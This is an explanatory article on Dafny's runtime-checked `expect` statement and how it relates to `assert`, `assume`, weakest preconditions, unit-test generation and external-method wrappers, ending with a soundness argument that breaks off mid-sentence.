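# Runtime-checked assumptions in program verification: Dafny's expect and similar statements

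## How a program verifier reasons about code

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification allows, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A verifier is a tool that attempts this proof before the program runs, and it is sound if every claim it proves is true of every actual run. A verifier also lets programmers state conditions that it assumes without proof. Often nothing checks these conditions later, but some languages have a statement, such as Dafny's `expect`, whose condition the verifier assumes and the program checks when it runs.

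Rustan Leino designed Dafny as a programming language whose syntax includes specifications. A single tool verifies a Dafny program and then compiles it to a conventional language such as C#, Java or Go. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) reports that Amazon Web Services has used Dafny to rebuild its authorization engine.

### What Dafny proves and what the computer runs

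The basic unit of a Dafny program is the method, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns results. This one is adapted from an example in Dafny's official tutorial, *Getting Started with Dafny*:

```dafny
method Spread(x: int, y: int) returns (low: int, high: int)
  requires 0 < y
  ensures low < x < high
{
  low := x - y;
  high := x + y;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true when a caller invokes the method. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must be true when the method returns. With x = 10 and y = 3, `Spread` returns 7 and 13, and 10 lies between them. Dafny proves that x lies between the two results for all integers x and all positive integers y, without running the code. If the programmer deletes the `requires` line, Dafny rejects the method because the postcondition can fail, as it does when x = 10 and y = −2 and the results are 12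 and 8.

The compiled program contains only the subtraction and the addition. Specifications are ghost code, which exists only for the proof and which the compiler removes. Programmers can also declare ghost variables and write lemmas, which are methods used only to establish a fact for the verifier. Removing all this is safe as long as every caller is verified too. But Dafny code often runs alongside ordinary C# or Java. If an unverified C# program calls the compiled `Spread` with y = −2, the compiled code doesn't check the precondition and returns 12 and 8.

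### From Dafny to Boogie to Z3

Dafny translates each method into Boogie, a much smaller language built for verification. The translation makes hidden obligations explicit. In an example from *Free Facts* (Bordis and Leino, 2025), the division `x := y/z` becomes an assertion that `z` is not zero, followed by the assignment. Array accesses similarly get an assertion that the index is in range.

The Boogie tool then produces a logical formula, the verification condition. For a method with body S, precondition Pre and postcondition Post, it has the form

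Pre ⇒ wp(S, Post)

together with some background axioms about numbers, sets and so on. The arrow means "implies", and wp stands for weakest precondition: the least demanding condition on the starting state which guarantees that running S ends in a state where Post is true.

Boogie works this out backwards from the end of the code. For an assignment, it replaces the variable in the goal with the expression assigned to it. The goal of `Spread` is low < x < high. Replacing high, which is assigned last, gives low < x < x + y. Replacing low then gives x − y < x < x + y, which simplifies to 0 < y. This is the precondition in the method's header, so the verification condition is true for all x and y.

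The last step uses Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), a paper on proving mathematical theorems in Dafny, explains that Z3 receives the negation of the verification condition, and that the program is verified if no values satisfy this negation. For `Spread`, Z3 would have to find a positive y for which x − y < x < x + y is false, and no such y exists. Sometimes Z3 stops without an answer or runs out of time, so a verification error can mean either that the code is wrong or only that the proof was too hard to find.

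A successful proof still depends on the tools being correct. Nezamabadi and colleagues point out that Dafny's standard verifier and compiler have not been proved correct, and that earlier work found soundness bugs in both.

### Assert and assume

Programmers can place conditions in the middle of a method as well as in its header. `assert P` states a condition that the verifier must prove at that point and may then use in the rest of the proof. `assume P` states a condition that the verifier may use without proving it. Bordis and Leino compare the assertion to a debit and the assumption to a credit. In terms of weakest preconditions, with Q for whatever must be true after the statement, the rules are:

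- wp(assert P, Q) = P ∧ Q
- wp(assume P, Q) = P ⇒ Q

The symbol ∧ means "and". An assertion gives the verifier more to prove, while an assumption gives it less, because an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

Suppose the programmer replaces the precondition of `Spread` with a statement about y at the top of the body. The two assignments still need 0 < y, so let Q be 0 < y, and let P be 3 < y. The table shows the result of both rules for three values of y.

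| y | P: 3 < y | Q: 0 < y | assert P gives P ∧ Q | assume P gives P ⇒ Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | true |
| −2 | false | false | false | true |

With no precondition left, the formula has to be true for every y. With the assertion, it is false when y = 2, so Dafny reports an error. With the assumption, it is always true, since every integer greater than 3 is also greater than 0, so `Spread` verifies. Yet the compiled method still returns 12 and 8 when x is 10 and y is −2. The proof does not match the program's behavior in the last row of the table, where the formula is true only because the assumption is false.

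This makes `assume` an unchecked assumption, which the verifier relies on but nothing tests. Bordis and Leino note that sound verification needs a justification for every assumption, and that Boogie does not supply one. According to the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual*, `assume` is meant to be temporary. The programmer assumes a fact to get on with the rest of the proof, and later turns the `assume` into an `assert`. Dafny warns about every `assume` until the programmer removes it or marks it with the attribute `{:axiom}`, which means accepting responsibility for its truth.

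The order of the statements matters. For a body that consists of `assert P`, then `assume R`, then some assignments, the two rules combine to give

Pre ⇒ P ∧ (R ⇒ Post′)

where Post′ is the postcondition after substitution for the assignments. P stands outside the inner implication, so R is no help in proving it. If the programmer swaps the first two statements, the formula becomes Pre ⇒ (R ⇒ (P ∧ Post′)), and now the proof of P may use R. An assumption affects what comes after it and leaves earlier obligations alone.

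### Why assuming false proves anything

The extreme case is `assume false`. By the rule for assumptions, wp(assume false, Q) is false ⇒ Q. An implication with a false left side is always true, so this holds for any Q, even 1 = 2. Every later assertion on that path therefore verifies, as does the postcondition.

Running an ordinary statement S cannot end in a state where false is true, because no such state exists, so wp(S, false) should always be false. *Weakest Preconditions*, a set of course notes, calls this the Law of Excluded Miracle. `assume false` breaks the law, because wp(`assume false`, false) is false ⇒ false, which is true. It can be a step in a proof but cannot be executed, and Dafny's compiler rejects it. Programmers do use it for debugging. When a method takes too long to verify, they put `assume false` in the body, which makes everything below it verify immediately, and then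 move it up or down until they find the slow assertion.

The same thing can happen by accident, and less visibly. If a method requires both 0 < y and y < 0, its assumptions contradict each other, and Dafny can prove any postcondition from them. The result is a vacuous proof: one that succeeds because its assumptions are contradictory or because no run reaches the point in question. Unreachable code gives a milder example. Inside the original `Spread`, with its precondition in place, the following lines verify:

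```dafny
if y < 0 {
  assert 1 == 2;
}
```

The precondition excludes negative y, so no permitted call enters the branch, and the vacuous proof is harmless. Some vacuous proofs are deliberate, since a proof by contradiction works by reaching a point where the assumptions conflict. But the dafny-lang community treats an unintended contradiction as serious, because the verifier reports success even though the programmer may have proved nothing about what the program does.

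### Callers see the contract, never the body

A method's precondition and postcondition together form its contract. When Dafny verifies code that calls `Spread`, it uses the contract and ignores the two assignments in its body. Boogie does this with assertions and assumptions, as before. Bordis and Leino explain that each clause of a contract becomes an assertion in one place and an assumption in another.

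| Clause | Verifier must prove it | Verifier may assume it |
|---|---|---|
| `requires` | at each call | at the start of the method's body |
| `ensures` | at the end of the method's body | after each call returns |

Each assumption in the right-hand column is justified by a matching proof obligation in the middle column. For example, the caller may assume low < x < high because the verifier proves it separately when checking the body.

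Take the call `low, high := Spread(10, 3)`. Leaving termination aside for the moment, its weakest precondition for a later goal Q is

0 < 3 ∧ for all low and high: (low < 10 < high ⇒ Q)

If Q is high > 10, the formula is true and the caller verifies. The proof fails if Q is high = 13, even though the program would compute 13, because the contract also allows a result of 11. Dafny's tutorial shows the same effect with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is non-negative. The verifier cannot prove in a caller that the method returns 3 for an input of 3, because a body that always returned 0 would also satisfy the contract.

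Verifying by contract keeps each proof small and lets programmers rewrite a body without affecting its callers' proofs. But a caller's proof also depends on any assumptions made in the callee's proof. With the version of `Spread` that assumes 3 < y and has no precondition, a caller with no `assume` in its own code could pass y = −2 and then prove that 10 lies between the results.

### Termination, and partial and total correctness

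A postcondition describes what is true when a method returns normally, meaning that the call ends and control and results go back to the caller. A method is partially correct if its postcondition holds whenever it returns normally, and totally correct if it is also guaranteed to return normally. A method that never returns is partially correct for any postcondition, because there is no return at which the postcondition could be false.

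The classical weakest precondition covers total correctness, which includes termination. Dafny also requires a proof of termination by default. For each loop and each recursive call, it needs an expression that gets smaller every time and cannot shrink forever. In a loop that counts i up to n, the expression n − i works because it drops by one on each pass and never goes below zero. The programmer can name the expression in a `decreases` clause, though Dafny often guesses it. The verifier then treats the decrease as one more assertion to prove. For a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and recursive methods, Nezamabadi and colleagues have proved in the theorem prover HOL4 that this style of reasoning is sound for total correctness, meaning that if a statement's computed precondition holds at the start, the statement finishes without a runtime error and the promised condition holds at the end.

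Writing `decreases *` waives the termination proof, and Dafny then accepts methods such as this one:

```dafny
method Never() returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 1 && r == 2
  decreases *
{
  r := Never();
}
```

The body of `Never` calls `Never` itself. After the call, the verifier assumes the postcondition, as it does after any call, and this is exactly what the body has to establish. The proof therefore succeeds even though no integer equals both 1 and 2. It is also sound for partial correctness, because `Never` calls itself forever and so never returns the impossible result. Any assertion placed after a call to `Never` verifies vacuously, and no run reaches it.

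Dafny limits the `decreases *` waiver in two ways. A method that calls a possibly non-terminating method must also be marked `decreases *`, so the weaker guarantee is visible in the header of every method that depends on it. Lemmas and other ghost methods cannot use the waiver. The compiler removes ghost code, so the running program would skip a lemma that looped forever and continue to code whose proof relied on a false claim.

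## What Dafny's expect statement does and what it is for

An `expect` statement puts a condition in the middle of a method, as `assert` and `assume` do. The verifier assumes the condition, and the compiled program tests it. The dafny-lang community documents two forms in the Dafny manual, one with a message and one without:

```dafny
expect 0 < y;
expect 0 < y, "y must be positive";
```

The compiler turns either form into a test at that point in the program. If the condition is true, execution continues. If it is false, the program prints an error message and halts immediately, so the method returns no result. The optional second part goes into this message and can be a value of any type, which the program converts to text as Dafny's `print` statement does. Without a second part, the program prints a default message.

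In this version of `Spread`, an `expect` takes the place of the precondition:

```dafny
method Spread(x: int, y: int) returns (low: int, high: int)
  ensures low < x < high
{
  expect 0 < y, "y must be positive";
  low := x - y;
  high := x + y;
}
```

Dafny accepts it. To the verifier, `expect` means the same as `assume`, so it follows the same rule:

wp(expect P, Q) = P ⇒ Q

The two assignments need 0 < y. P and Q are therefore both 0 < y, and the formula is true for every y. The call `Spread(10, 3)` returns 7 and 13, as before. `Spread(10, -2)` wrongly returned 12 and 8 when the body had an `assume`, but with the `expect` it halts and prints "y must be positive". The proof can rely on 0 < y because the assignments run only after the test has passed.

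If an `expect` replaces the precondition `requires 0 < y`, Dafny callers no longer have to prove that their argument is positive, and a bad call goes unnoticed until it runs. A method can also have both. Dafny callers must then still prove that the argument is positive, while the runtime test catches bad calls from unverified code, such as a C# program that passes −2. In that case the `expect` adds nothing to the verifier's assumptions, since the precondition already states the same fact.

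### Compared with assert and assume

| Statement | Must the verifier prove the condition? | May the verifier use it afterwards? | Does the running program test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert` | yes | yes | no |
| `assume` | no | yes | no |
| `expect` | no | yes | yes |

The compiler drops an `assert` because a proved condition needs no test. It does not compile an `assume` unless the programmer has marked it `{:axiom}`, and even then it inserts no test. The dafny-lang community suggests changing an `assume` to an `expect` as an alternative to proving the condition, so that the program at least tests it at run time.

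Labeled assertions, such as `assert Positive: 0 < y;`, are the one exception to the middle column. The verifier proves the assertion but leaves it out of later proofs until the programmer writes `reveal Positive;`. Programmers use this to avoid giving the solver too many facts that it does not need.

### Why the condition cannot be ghost

The running program has to compute the condition of an `expect`, and the message too if there is one. Neither can therefore contain ghost code, which the compiler removes. Dafny's catalogue of error messages has a less obvious case:

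```dafny
method m(ghost b: bool)
{
  var x := 0;
  if b { expect x == 0; }
}
```

Dafny rejects the `expect` even though its condition, `x == 0`, is ordinary code. The `if` depends on the variable `b`, which does not exist in the compiled program, so there would be no way to determine at run time whether to run the test. Everything inside the `if` is therefore ghost, and the catalogue's advice is to use `assert` there instead. The same error appears when an `expect` is in the body of a ghost method.

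A related problem is that a program cannot test a condition on infinitely many values. It can go through a finite sequence to test that every element is positive, but testing that a function is positive for every integer would never finish. When Dafny compiles a condition of the form "for all i", it looks for a lower and an upper bound on i, and reports an error if it cannot find a finite set of values to try. An `assume` has no such restriction, so a programmer cannot always replace an `assume` with an `expect`.

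### Halting when a call reports failure

Dafny methods often report failure through their return value. The manual defines a type for this, `Outcome<T>`, whose values are either `Success` with a result of type T or `Failure` with an error message. The type has three functions. `IsFailure` tells the two cases apart, `PropagateFailure` prepares a failure for passing on to the next caller, and `Extract` takes the result out of a success. `Extract` has the precondition `!IsFailure()`, where `!` means "not". A method that halves even numbers could use the type like this:

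```dafny
method Half(n: int) returns (r: Outcome<int>)
{
  if n % 2 != 0 { return Failure("odd number"); }
  return Success(n / 2);
}
```

A caller can write `var h :- Half(n);`, where the symbol `:-` replaces the usual `:=`. Dafny treats this line as shorthand for the following code, in which `result` stands for the caller's own first return value:

```dafny
var tmp := Half(n);
if tmp.IsFailure() {
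  result := tmp.PropagateFailure();
  return;
}
var h := tmp.Extract();
```

With n = 10, h becomes 5. With n = 7, the caller returns early, by a normal return, and passes the failure to its own caller, which can then handle it in its own way.

The form `var h :- expect Half(n);` replaces the early return with a checked assumption:

```dafny
var tmp := Half(n);
expect !tmp.IsFailure(), tmp;
var h := tmp.Extract();
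```

With n = 10 the result is again 5. With n = 7 the program halts, and the error message includes the failure value because `tmp` is the second part of the `expect`. In both versions the verifier must prove the precondition of `Extract`. It can do so in the early-return version because the `if` has already handled failures, and in the other version because it assumes the condition in the `expect`.

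The dafny-lang community calls this form "assign or halt". It is shorter than the early return because the caller does not pass failures on, so its return type does not need to represent them. Dafny also accepts `:- assume`, which assumes success without a test, and `:- assert`, which requires a proof of success. The proof would fail for `Half`, which has no postcondition and so does not guarantee success. According to Dafny's *Publishing release 3.0.0-PreRelease2*, these two forms were added after `:- expect`.

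### Origin in unit testing

Programmers have good reason to test verified Dafny code because the proof covers the Dafny source, while the computer runs a translation of it, often together with libraries in other languages. Fedchin, Dean and colleagues describe three testing tools in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* and present `expect` as part of one of them, the unit-testing framework DUnit. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on chosen inputs and checks the result. The other two tools are DMock, which creates objects for use in tests, and DTest, which writes tests automatically.

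Both halves of DUnit entered the language with version 3.0.0. The release notes for that version of Dafny list `expect` under the name "check-or-halt". Notes for an earlier pre-release of Dafny 3.0.0 add the attribute `{:test}`, which marks a method as a unit test and at first worked only for C#. A test of the original `Spread`, with its precondition, could look like this:

```dafny
method {:test} TestSpread() {
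  var low, high := Spread(10, 3);
  expect low == 7 && high == 13;
}
```

An `assert` in place of this `expect` would fail to verify, because the contract of `Spread` guarantees only that 10 lies between the results. The `expect` lets a programmer check the exact numbers without strengthening the contract. But the verifier would also accept `expect low == 8`, so a test like this is useful only if somebody runs it.

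The command `dafny test` runs every method with the `{:test}` attribute. These methods take no inputs, so each test has to supply the arguments for the code it calls, as `TestSpread` does. A failed `expect` halts only the test that contains it, and the second part of the `expect` becomes the failure message. The form `:- expect` is convenient here too, since it lets a test call a method that may fail and stop if it does.

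### Tests that the verifier helps to write

DTest uses the verifier to find test inputs. It inserts `assert false` at a chosen point in the Boogie translation of a method and has the verifier try to prove the assertion. The proof can succeed only if the code at that point is dead, meaning that no permitted input reaches it. Otherwise the solver normally produces a counterexample, a set of input values that leads to the false assertion. DTest passes these values to the method in a unit test and turns the method's postconditions into `expect` statements that check the result.

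Fedchin and colleagues illustrate this with `LexLeq`, a function from the AWS Encryption SDK, an encryption library. It takes two sequences of bytes, x and y, and a position n. It returns true if x is equal to y or comes before it in dictionary order, counting from position n. The researchers added a postcondition for the example: if the result is true, then n is the length of x or n is not the length of y. DTest generated this test, where `|d0|` is the length of `d0` and `||` means "or":

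```dafny
method {:test} test() {
  var d0: seq<int> := [0, 133, 188];
  var d1: seq<int> := [0, 133, 187];
  var r0 := LexLeq(d0, d1, 1);
  expect r0 ==> 1 == |d0| || 1 != |d1|;
}
```

The compiler translates it into C# roughly as follows:

```csharp
[Xunit.Fact]
public static void test() {
  var d0 = Sequence<int>.From(0, 133, 188);
  var d1 = Sequence<int>.From(0, 133, 187);
  bool r0 = LexLeq(d0, d1, 1);
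  if (r0 && d0.Count != 1 && d1.Count == 1)
    throw new Dafny.Exception();
}
```

The first line marks the method as a test for xUnit, a C# testing framework. The `if` checks the negation of the expected condition. The program halts by throwing an exception, the usual way to abort an operation in C#.

Indices start at 0, so the comparison begins with the second byte of each sequence. Both are 133, so `LexLeq` moves on to 188 and 187. Since 188 is larger, `LexLeq` returns false and the test passes. The test would also have passed if `LexLeq` had wrongly returned true, because `d1` has three elements and the right side of the implication is true either way, so on this input the test can reveal a crash but not a wrong answer.

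A generated check is only as strong as the postcondition it comes from. The dafny-lang community gives a stronger example for `dafny generate-tests`, the command that generates such tests. In this example, the postcondition of a method `Max` requires the result to equal the larger of its two inputs. One generated test calls `Max(1, 0)` and expects the result to equal `if 1 > 0 then 1 else 0`, so the test fails if the result is anything other than 1.

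DTest also uses `expect` to guard against bad inputs. The solver's counterexamples are sometimes wrong, and a test built from one may break the method's precondition. In the `LexLeq` test, DTest would insert the following line before the call:

```dafny
expect 1 <= |d0| && 1 <= |d1|, "Unmet precondition";
```

If this check fails, the programmer can see that the fault lies in the test and not in `LexLeq`.

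Fedchin and colleagues tried DTest on a library of Dafny utilities and on the part of the AWS Encryption SDK written in Dafny. They measured statement coverage (the share of statements in the compiled C# code that the tests executed) and branch coverage (the share of possible outcomes at the code's decision points that the tests reached).

| Library | Lines of Dafny | Methods | Generated tests | Statement coverage | Branch coverage |
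|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny utilities | 1,382 | 165 | 223 | 79% | 84% |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 4,596 | 271 | 695 | 62% | 58% |

Generating all 918 tests took 158 minutes. The Encryption SDK's developers aim to cover 80% of statements and 35% of branches with their hand-written tests. The generated tests fell short of the statement target but exceeded the branch target. Coverage was lower on the SDK partly because it makes heavy use of traits, Dafny's version of interfaces, which DTest only partly supports.

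Of the 918 tests, 85 were unreliable, meaning they broke a precondition or some other rule that the tested code relies on. Runtime checks stopped 80 of these early. Coverage also doesn't measure how well a test checks the answer. About half of the generated tests did not check the returned value, because the tested method had no postcondition to turn into an `expect`. Such tests can still expose crashes.

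### Checking results from external code

Dafny programs can call methods written in other languages. The programmer declares such a method with the attribute `{:extern}` and gives it no body. The dafny-lang community's example is a random-number generator that should return a number smaller than its input:

```dafny
method {:extern} Random(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r < n
```

The type `nat` contains the non-negative integers. Dafny has no body to verify here, so it assumes the postcondition without checking it. If the external code returns 9 for an input of 6, the caller's proof relies on 9 < 6.

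The manual's remedy is to remove the postcondition from `Random` and put it on a wrapper, a second method that calls `Random` and tests the result:

```dafny
method {:extern} Random(n: nat) returns (r: nat)  // promises nothing about n now

method Random'(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r < n  // callers rely on this line
{
  r := Random(n);
  expect r < n;  // tested on every call
}
```

The verifier must show that r < n at the end of `Random'`, and the `expect` statement lets it assume this. When the program runs, `Random'(6)` returns 4 if `Random` returns 4, and halts if `Random` returns 9.

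The manual describes two faults in this wrapper. One is that the verifier assumes r ≥ 0, because `Random` is declared to return a `nat`, but nothing tests this at runtime. If the external code returned −5 for an input of 6, the check would pass because −5 is less than 6. A caller could then use the result as an index into an array of six elements. Dafny would accept the array access as safe, and the program would try to access element −5.

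The manual's corrected version declares the result of `Random` as an `int`, which may be negative, and adds 0 ≤ r to the `expect`. The verifier must then get the sign of r from the tested condition instead of the declaration.

The other fault concerns an input of 0, which `nat` allows. No non-negative number is smaller than 0, so `Random` has no correct answer to give. In the original wrapper, a return value of −1 would even pass the check, because −1 < 0. With the negative-number fault corrected, `Random'(0)` could never return, since every possible r fails the test 0 ≤ r < 0. The manual therefore adds the precondition `n != 0` to both methods. With both corrections, the code becomes:

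```dafny
method {:extern} Random(n: nat) returns (r: int)
  requires n != 0

method Random'(n: nat) returns (r: int)
  requires n != 0
  ensures 0 <= r < n
{
  r := Random(n);
  expect 0 <= r < n;
}
```

The result of `Random'` is also now an `int`. If it were still a `nat`, Dafny would require a proof at the assignment that r is not negative, one line before the `expect` makes that fact available. Callers can still rely on r being at least 0, because the postcondition states it.

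The corrected wrapper checks only the calls that happen, and only the range of their results. An external method that always returned 0 would pass, although it would be useless as a random-number generator. A check placed after a call never runs if the call doesn't return. One of the tests that DTest generated for the Encryption SDK was still running after two hours, when the researchers stopped it. The cause was an external .NET encryption library that did not behave as the SDK's developers had expected.

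Dafny 4.0 (2023) introduced the compiler option `--test-assumptions Externs`, which inserts tests of the contracts on external methods, so programmers do not have to write every wrapper by hand. If a test fails, the program halts as it does at a failed `expect`. The manual still describes the option as experimental.

### Debugging a failed proof

When Dafny cannot prove an assertion, running the program can help to tell whether the assertion is false or the proof is just too hard to find. The dafny-lang community suggests following the assertion with an `expect` that has the same condition:

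```dafny
assert P;
expect P;
```

The `--no-verify` option makes Dafny compile and run the program without attempting the proof. If the program halts at the `expect`, the assertion is false for that input, so the programmer has a counterexample to study.

The condition `((1 + a*a)*c) / (1 + a*a) == c` is true for all integers a and c, because it multiplies c by a positive number and then divides by the same number. But multiplying variables together is hard for the solver, and in an example in the manual, Dafny fails to prove the condition under a tight resource limit. An `expect` with this condition would never halt the program, whatever values the programmer tried. The similar condition `(c / (1 + a*a)) * (1 + a*a) == c` divides first and is false for some values. With a = 1 and c = 3, integer division gives 3 / 2 = 1, and multiplying by 2 gives 2 instead of 3. An `expect` with this condition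 would halt the program on those values, which shows that the condition can't be proved.

Passing runs make it more reasonable to keep working on the proof, but they prove nothing about untested inputs. After solving the problem, the programmer can delete both statements.

### Testing the compiler

The same pair of statements can test Dafny's compiler. If Dafny proves P, then P should be true whenever the program reaches that point. If the `expect` still fails, the compiled program differs from the verified source, which the dafny-lang community attributes to a compiler bug. This assumes the proof was sound. A bug in the verifier, or a false `assume` earlier in the program, could also let Dafny prove a condition that fails at run time.

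Such bugs do occur. *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues, 2022) describes XDsmith, a tool that generates random Dafny programs whose correct verification result is known. Over three months, XDsmith found 31 new bugs, all of which Dafny's developers confirmed. Ten came from tests of the verifier and 21 from tests of the compilers.

XDsmith looks for compiler bugs by translating one program into C#, Java, Go and JavaScript and comparing what the four versions print. If all four compilers make the same mistake, the outputs agree and the comparison misses it. An `assert` followed by an `expect` of the same condition could still catch that mistake, because the `expect` checks at run time what the verifier proved, but it checks only the condition that the programmer wrote.

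### Why the assertion must come first

Debugging and compiler testing both depend on the order of the two statements. The weakest-precondition rules show why. The recommended order gives

wp(assert P; expect P, Q) = P ∧ (P ⇒ Q) = P ∧ Q

The verifier has to prove P, exactly as it would for the assertion alone. In the reverse order, the assumption comes first:

wp(expect P; assert P, Q) = P ⇒ (P ∧ Q) = P ⇒ Q

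This is the formula for `expect P` alone. The assertion adds nothing, because the verifier has already assumed the condition it is supposed to prove.

Suppose `Spread` has no precondition and its body begins with such a pair, where P is `0 < y`. Dafny reports an error if the assertion comes first, since `y` may be negative, but verifies the method if the `expect` comes first.

Both versions compile to the same program, because the compiler drops the `assert` and keeps the `expect`, so either one halts when y is −2. A programmer who uses the reversed pair to test the compiler could easily mistake that halt for a compiler bug, but the verifier never proved 0 < y, and the compiler has translated the method correctly.

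## Why assuming the condition is sound if failure halts the program

The verifier uses the same rule for `expect` and `assume`, yet `Spread(10, -2)` returned a wrong answer with `assume` and halted with `expect`. The difference comes from what the compiled program does when the condition is false.

### How a run can end

A state is the value of every variable at one moment, and a run is one execution of a piece of code from a given starting state. Each run has one of three outcomes:

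- It returns normally, in some final state.
- It halts at a failed check.
- It continues forever.

A power cut or a lack of memory also prevents a normal return, so here they count as halts.

The soundness theorem is about the first outcome. For a method with body S, precondition Pre and postcondition Post:

> If Pre ⇒ wp(S, Post) is true in every state, then every run of S that starts with Pre true and returns normally ends with Post true.

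This is partial correctness, so a run that halts or continues forever cannot be a counterexample.

### A small language with expect

The proof is easiest to follow in a language with only four kinds of statement.

| Statement | What the running program does | wp(statement, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| `x := E` | stores the value of E in x | Q with E in place of x |
| `S; T` | runs S and, if S ends normally, runs T | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
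| `if B {S} else {T}` | runs S if B is true and T if it is false | (B ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(T, Q)) |
| `expect P` | continues with nothing changed if P is true, and halts if it is false | P ⇒ Q |

The symbol ¬ means "not". The table applies when E, B and P always have a value. Dafny checks this separately, with assertions it adds when translating to Boogie. In `expect 10 / x > 1`, the verifier assumes that the comparison is true but must still prove that x is not zero.

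This method uses all four kinds of statement:

```dafny
method Gap(a: int, b: int) returns (g: int)
  ensures 0 < g
{
  if a < b { g := b - a; } else { g := a - b; }
  expect g != 0, "the numbers are equal";
}
```

Working backwards, the goal 0 < g becomes g ≠ 0 ⇒ 0 < g before the `expect`. The `if` then splits this into two parts:

- a < b ⇒ (b − a ≠ 0 ⇒ 0 < b − a)
- a ≥ b ⇒ (a − b ≠ 0 ⇒ 0 < a − b)

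Both are true for all integers, so `Gap` verifies without a precondition. `Gap(3, 8)` returns 5, and `Gap(4, 4)` halts.

### The proof

It helps to prove a slightly more general claim, with any condition Q in place of the postcondition:

> If wp(S, Q) is true in the starting state and S ends normally, then Q is true in the final state.

The theorem follows from the claim by taking Q to be Post. If Pre is true at the start and Pre ⇒ wp(S, Post) is true in every state, then wp(S, Post) is true at the start, so the claim applies.

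Every program in the small language is built from assignments and `expect` statements using sequencing and `if`. The proof therefore first establishes the claim for these two basic statements, then shows that if the claim holds for S and T, it also holds for `S; T` and for an `if` that chooses between them.

The assignment `x := E` sets x to the value of E and changes nothing else. So Q is true afterwards exactly when the formula in the table, Q with E in place of x, was true before.

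Suppose that P ⇒ Q is true before `expect P` runs and that the statement ends normally. It ends normally only if P was true, so P was true, and with P ⇒ Q this implies Q. Testing P changes no variables, so Q is still true afterward.

For `S; T`, suppose wp(S, wp(T, Q)) is true at the start and the whole sequence ends normally. Then S ended normally in some intermediate state, and T ran from that state and ended normally. The claim for S, with wp(T, Q) as its goal, shows that wp(T, Q) is true in the intermediate state. The claim for T then shows that Q is true at the end. If S halts the program, T never runs, and there is no final state to consider.

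For an `if`, suppose B is true. The left half of the formula then gives wp(S, Q), and the program runs S, so the claim for S gives Q at the end. If B is false, the same argument with the right half and T completes the proof.

### The step that fails for assume

If the programmer replaces the `expect` in `Gap` with `assume {:axiom} g != 0;`, the verifier's formulas stay the same and the method still verifies. The proof's arguments for assignment, sequencing and `if` don't change either. But the argument for `expect` depends on control passing the statement only if P was true. Control always passes an `assume`, so the program can end normally even if P was false, and Q does not follow from P ⇒ Q.

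| Call | g before the statement | g ≠ 0 ⇒ 0 < g | 0 < g | With `expect` | With `assume {:axiom}` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Gap(3, 8)` | 5 | true | true | returns 5 | returns 5 |
| `Gap(4, 4)` | 0 | true | false | halts | returns 0 |

In the second row, the verifier's formula is true but the postcondition is false. This can happen only when P is false, which is exactly when `expect` halts the program.

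A verifier can also justify an assumption by limiting the proof to certain runs, even if the program does nothing to stop the others. Bordis and Leino give an example from languages like C, where `x := malloc(1024)` requests 1,024 bytes of memory. A verifier may cover only runs that do not exhaust the memory, and assume after the request that x is a valid address for a block of that size. But `malloc` in C returns a null address on failure, and a program that does not check for this can continue and produce a wrong result, which the proof does not cover. The proof also does not cover a run in which an `expect` fails, but that run halts before it can return a result.

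### Loops and method calls

The theorem also covers loops, which the verifier handles through an invariant, a condition that must be true before the first pass and after every pass. Here is a loop with a check inside:

```dafny
method Total(a: seq<int>) returns (t: int)
  ensures 0 <= t
{
  t := 0;
  for i := 0 to |a|
    invariant 0 <= t
  {
    expect 0 <= a[i], "negative item";
    t := t + a[i];
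  }
}
```

The verifier must prove that each pass preserves the invariant:

0 ≤ t ⇒ (0 ≤ a[i] ⇒ 0 ≤ t + a[i])

This is true for all integers. A run that returns normally makes a finite number of passes, and each pass ends normally. The claim therefore applies to each pass in turn, so the invariant is still true when the loop ends. For the sequence [4, 2, 5], `Total` returns 11. For [4, −9, 5], it halts during the second pass, when t is 4, without adding −9.

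The argument for method calls is similar. A run that returns normally contains finitely many calls, all of which have returned. The theorem applies first to the calls that make no further calls, then to their callers, and so on. The argument works only if a halt in a called method also stops the caller. Otherwise the caller could continue after a call that never established its postcondition.

### Halting compared with running forever

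Edsger Dijkstra, who introduced weakest preconditions, described two versions of them in his 1976 book *A Discipline of Programming*. The ordinary weakest precondition, wp, guarantees that a statement S terminates and that the postcondition Q is true at the end. The weakest liberal precondition, wlp, guarantees only that if S terminates, Q is true at the end.

The strict version counts a halt as a failure to terminate properly. Under this version, `expect P` would need the formula P ∧ Q, because P must be true for the program to get past the check. Dafny uses the liberal version, where the formula is P ⇒ Q. However, Dafny takes the strict view of loops by default and requires a proof that they terminate.

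| Treatment | Formula for `expect P` | May a loop run forever? |
|---|---|---|
| strict (wp) | P ∧ Q | no |
| liberal (wlp) | P ⇒ Q | yes |
| Dafny by default | P ⇒ Q | no |
| Dafny with `decreases *` | P ⇒ Q | yes |

By default, Dafny proves more than partial correctness because it also rules out running forever. A run that starts with the precondition true either returns normally with the postcondition true or halts.

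The termination proof may itself depend on a checked assumption:

```dafny
method CountDown(k: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures n == 0
{
  n := k;
  while n != 0
    decreases n
  {
    expect 0 < n;
    n := n - 1;
  }
}
```

According to the dafny-lang community, an integer in a `decreases` clause must not be negative at the start of a pass, and the `expect` ensures this. `CountDown(3)` returns 0, and `CountDown(-1)` halts on the first pass. If `assume {:axiom}` replaces the `expect`, the method still verifies, but `CountDown(-1)` counts down through −2 and −3 and never reaches 0, so the unchecked assumption has made the termination proof wrong too.

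The liberal version also explains `expect false`. The formula for `expect false` is true for every Q, just like the formula for `assume false`. No computer can execute `assume false`, but a computer can easily execute `expect false` by halting every time.

### A separate postcondition for halting

Dafny's rule for `expect` places no requirement on the state in which the program halts. A more general rule uses two postconditions: Q must be true if the statement ends normally, and H must be true if the program halts. For a statement `check P`, which tests P and halts if it is false, the rule is

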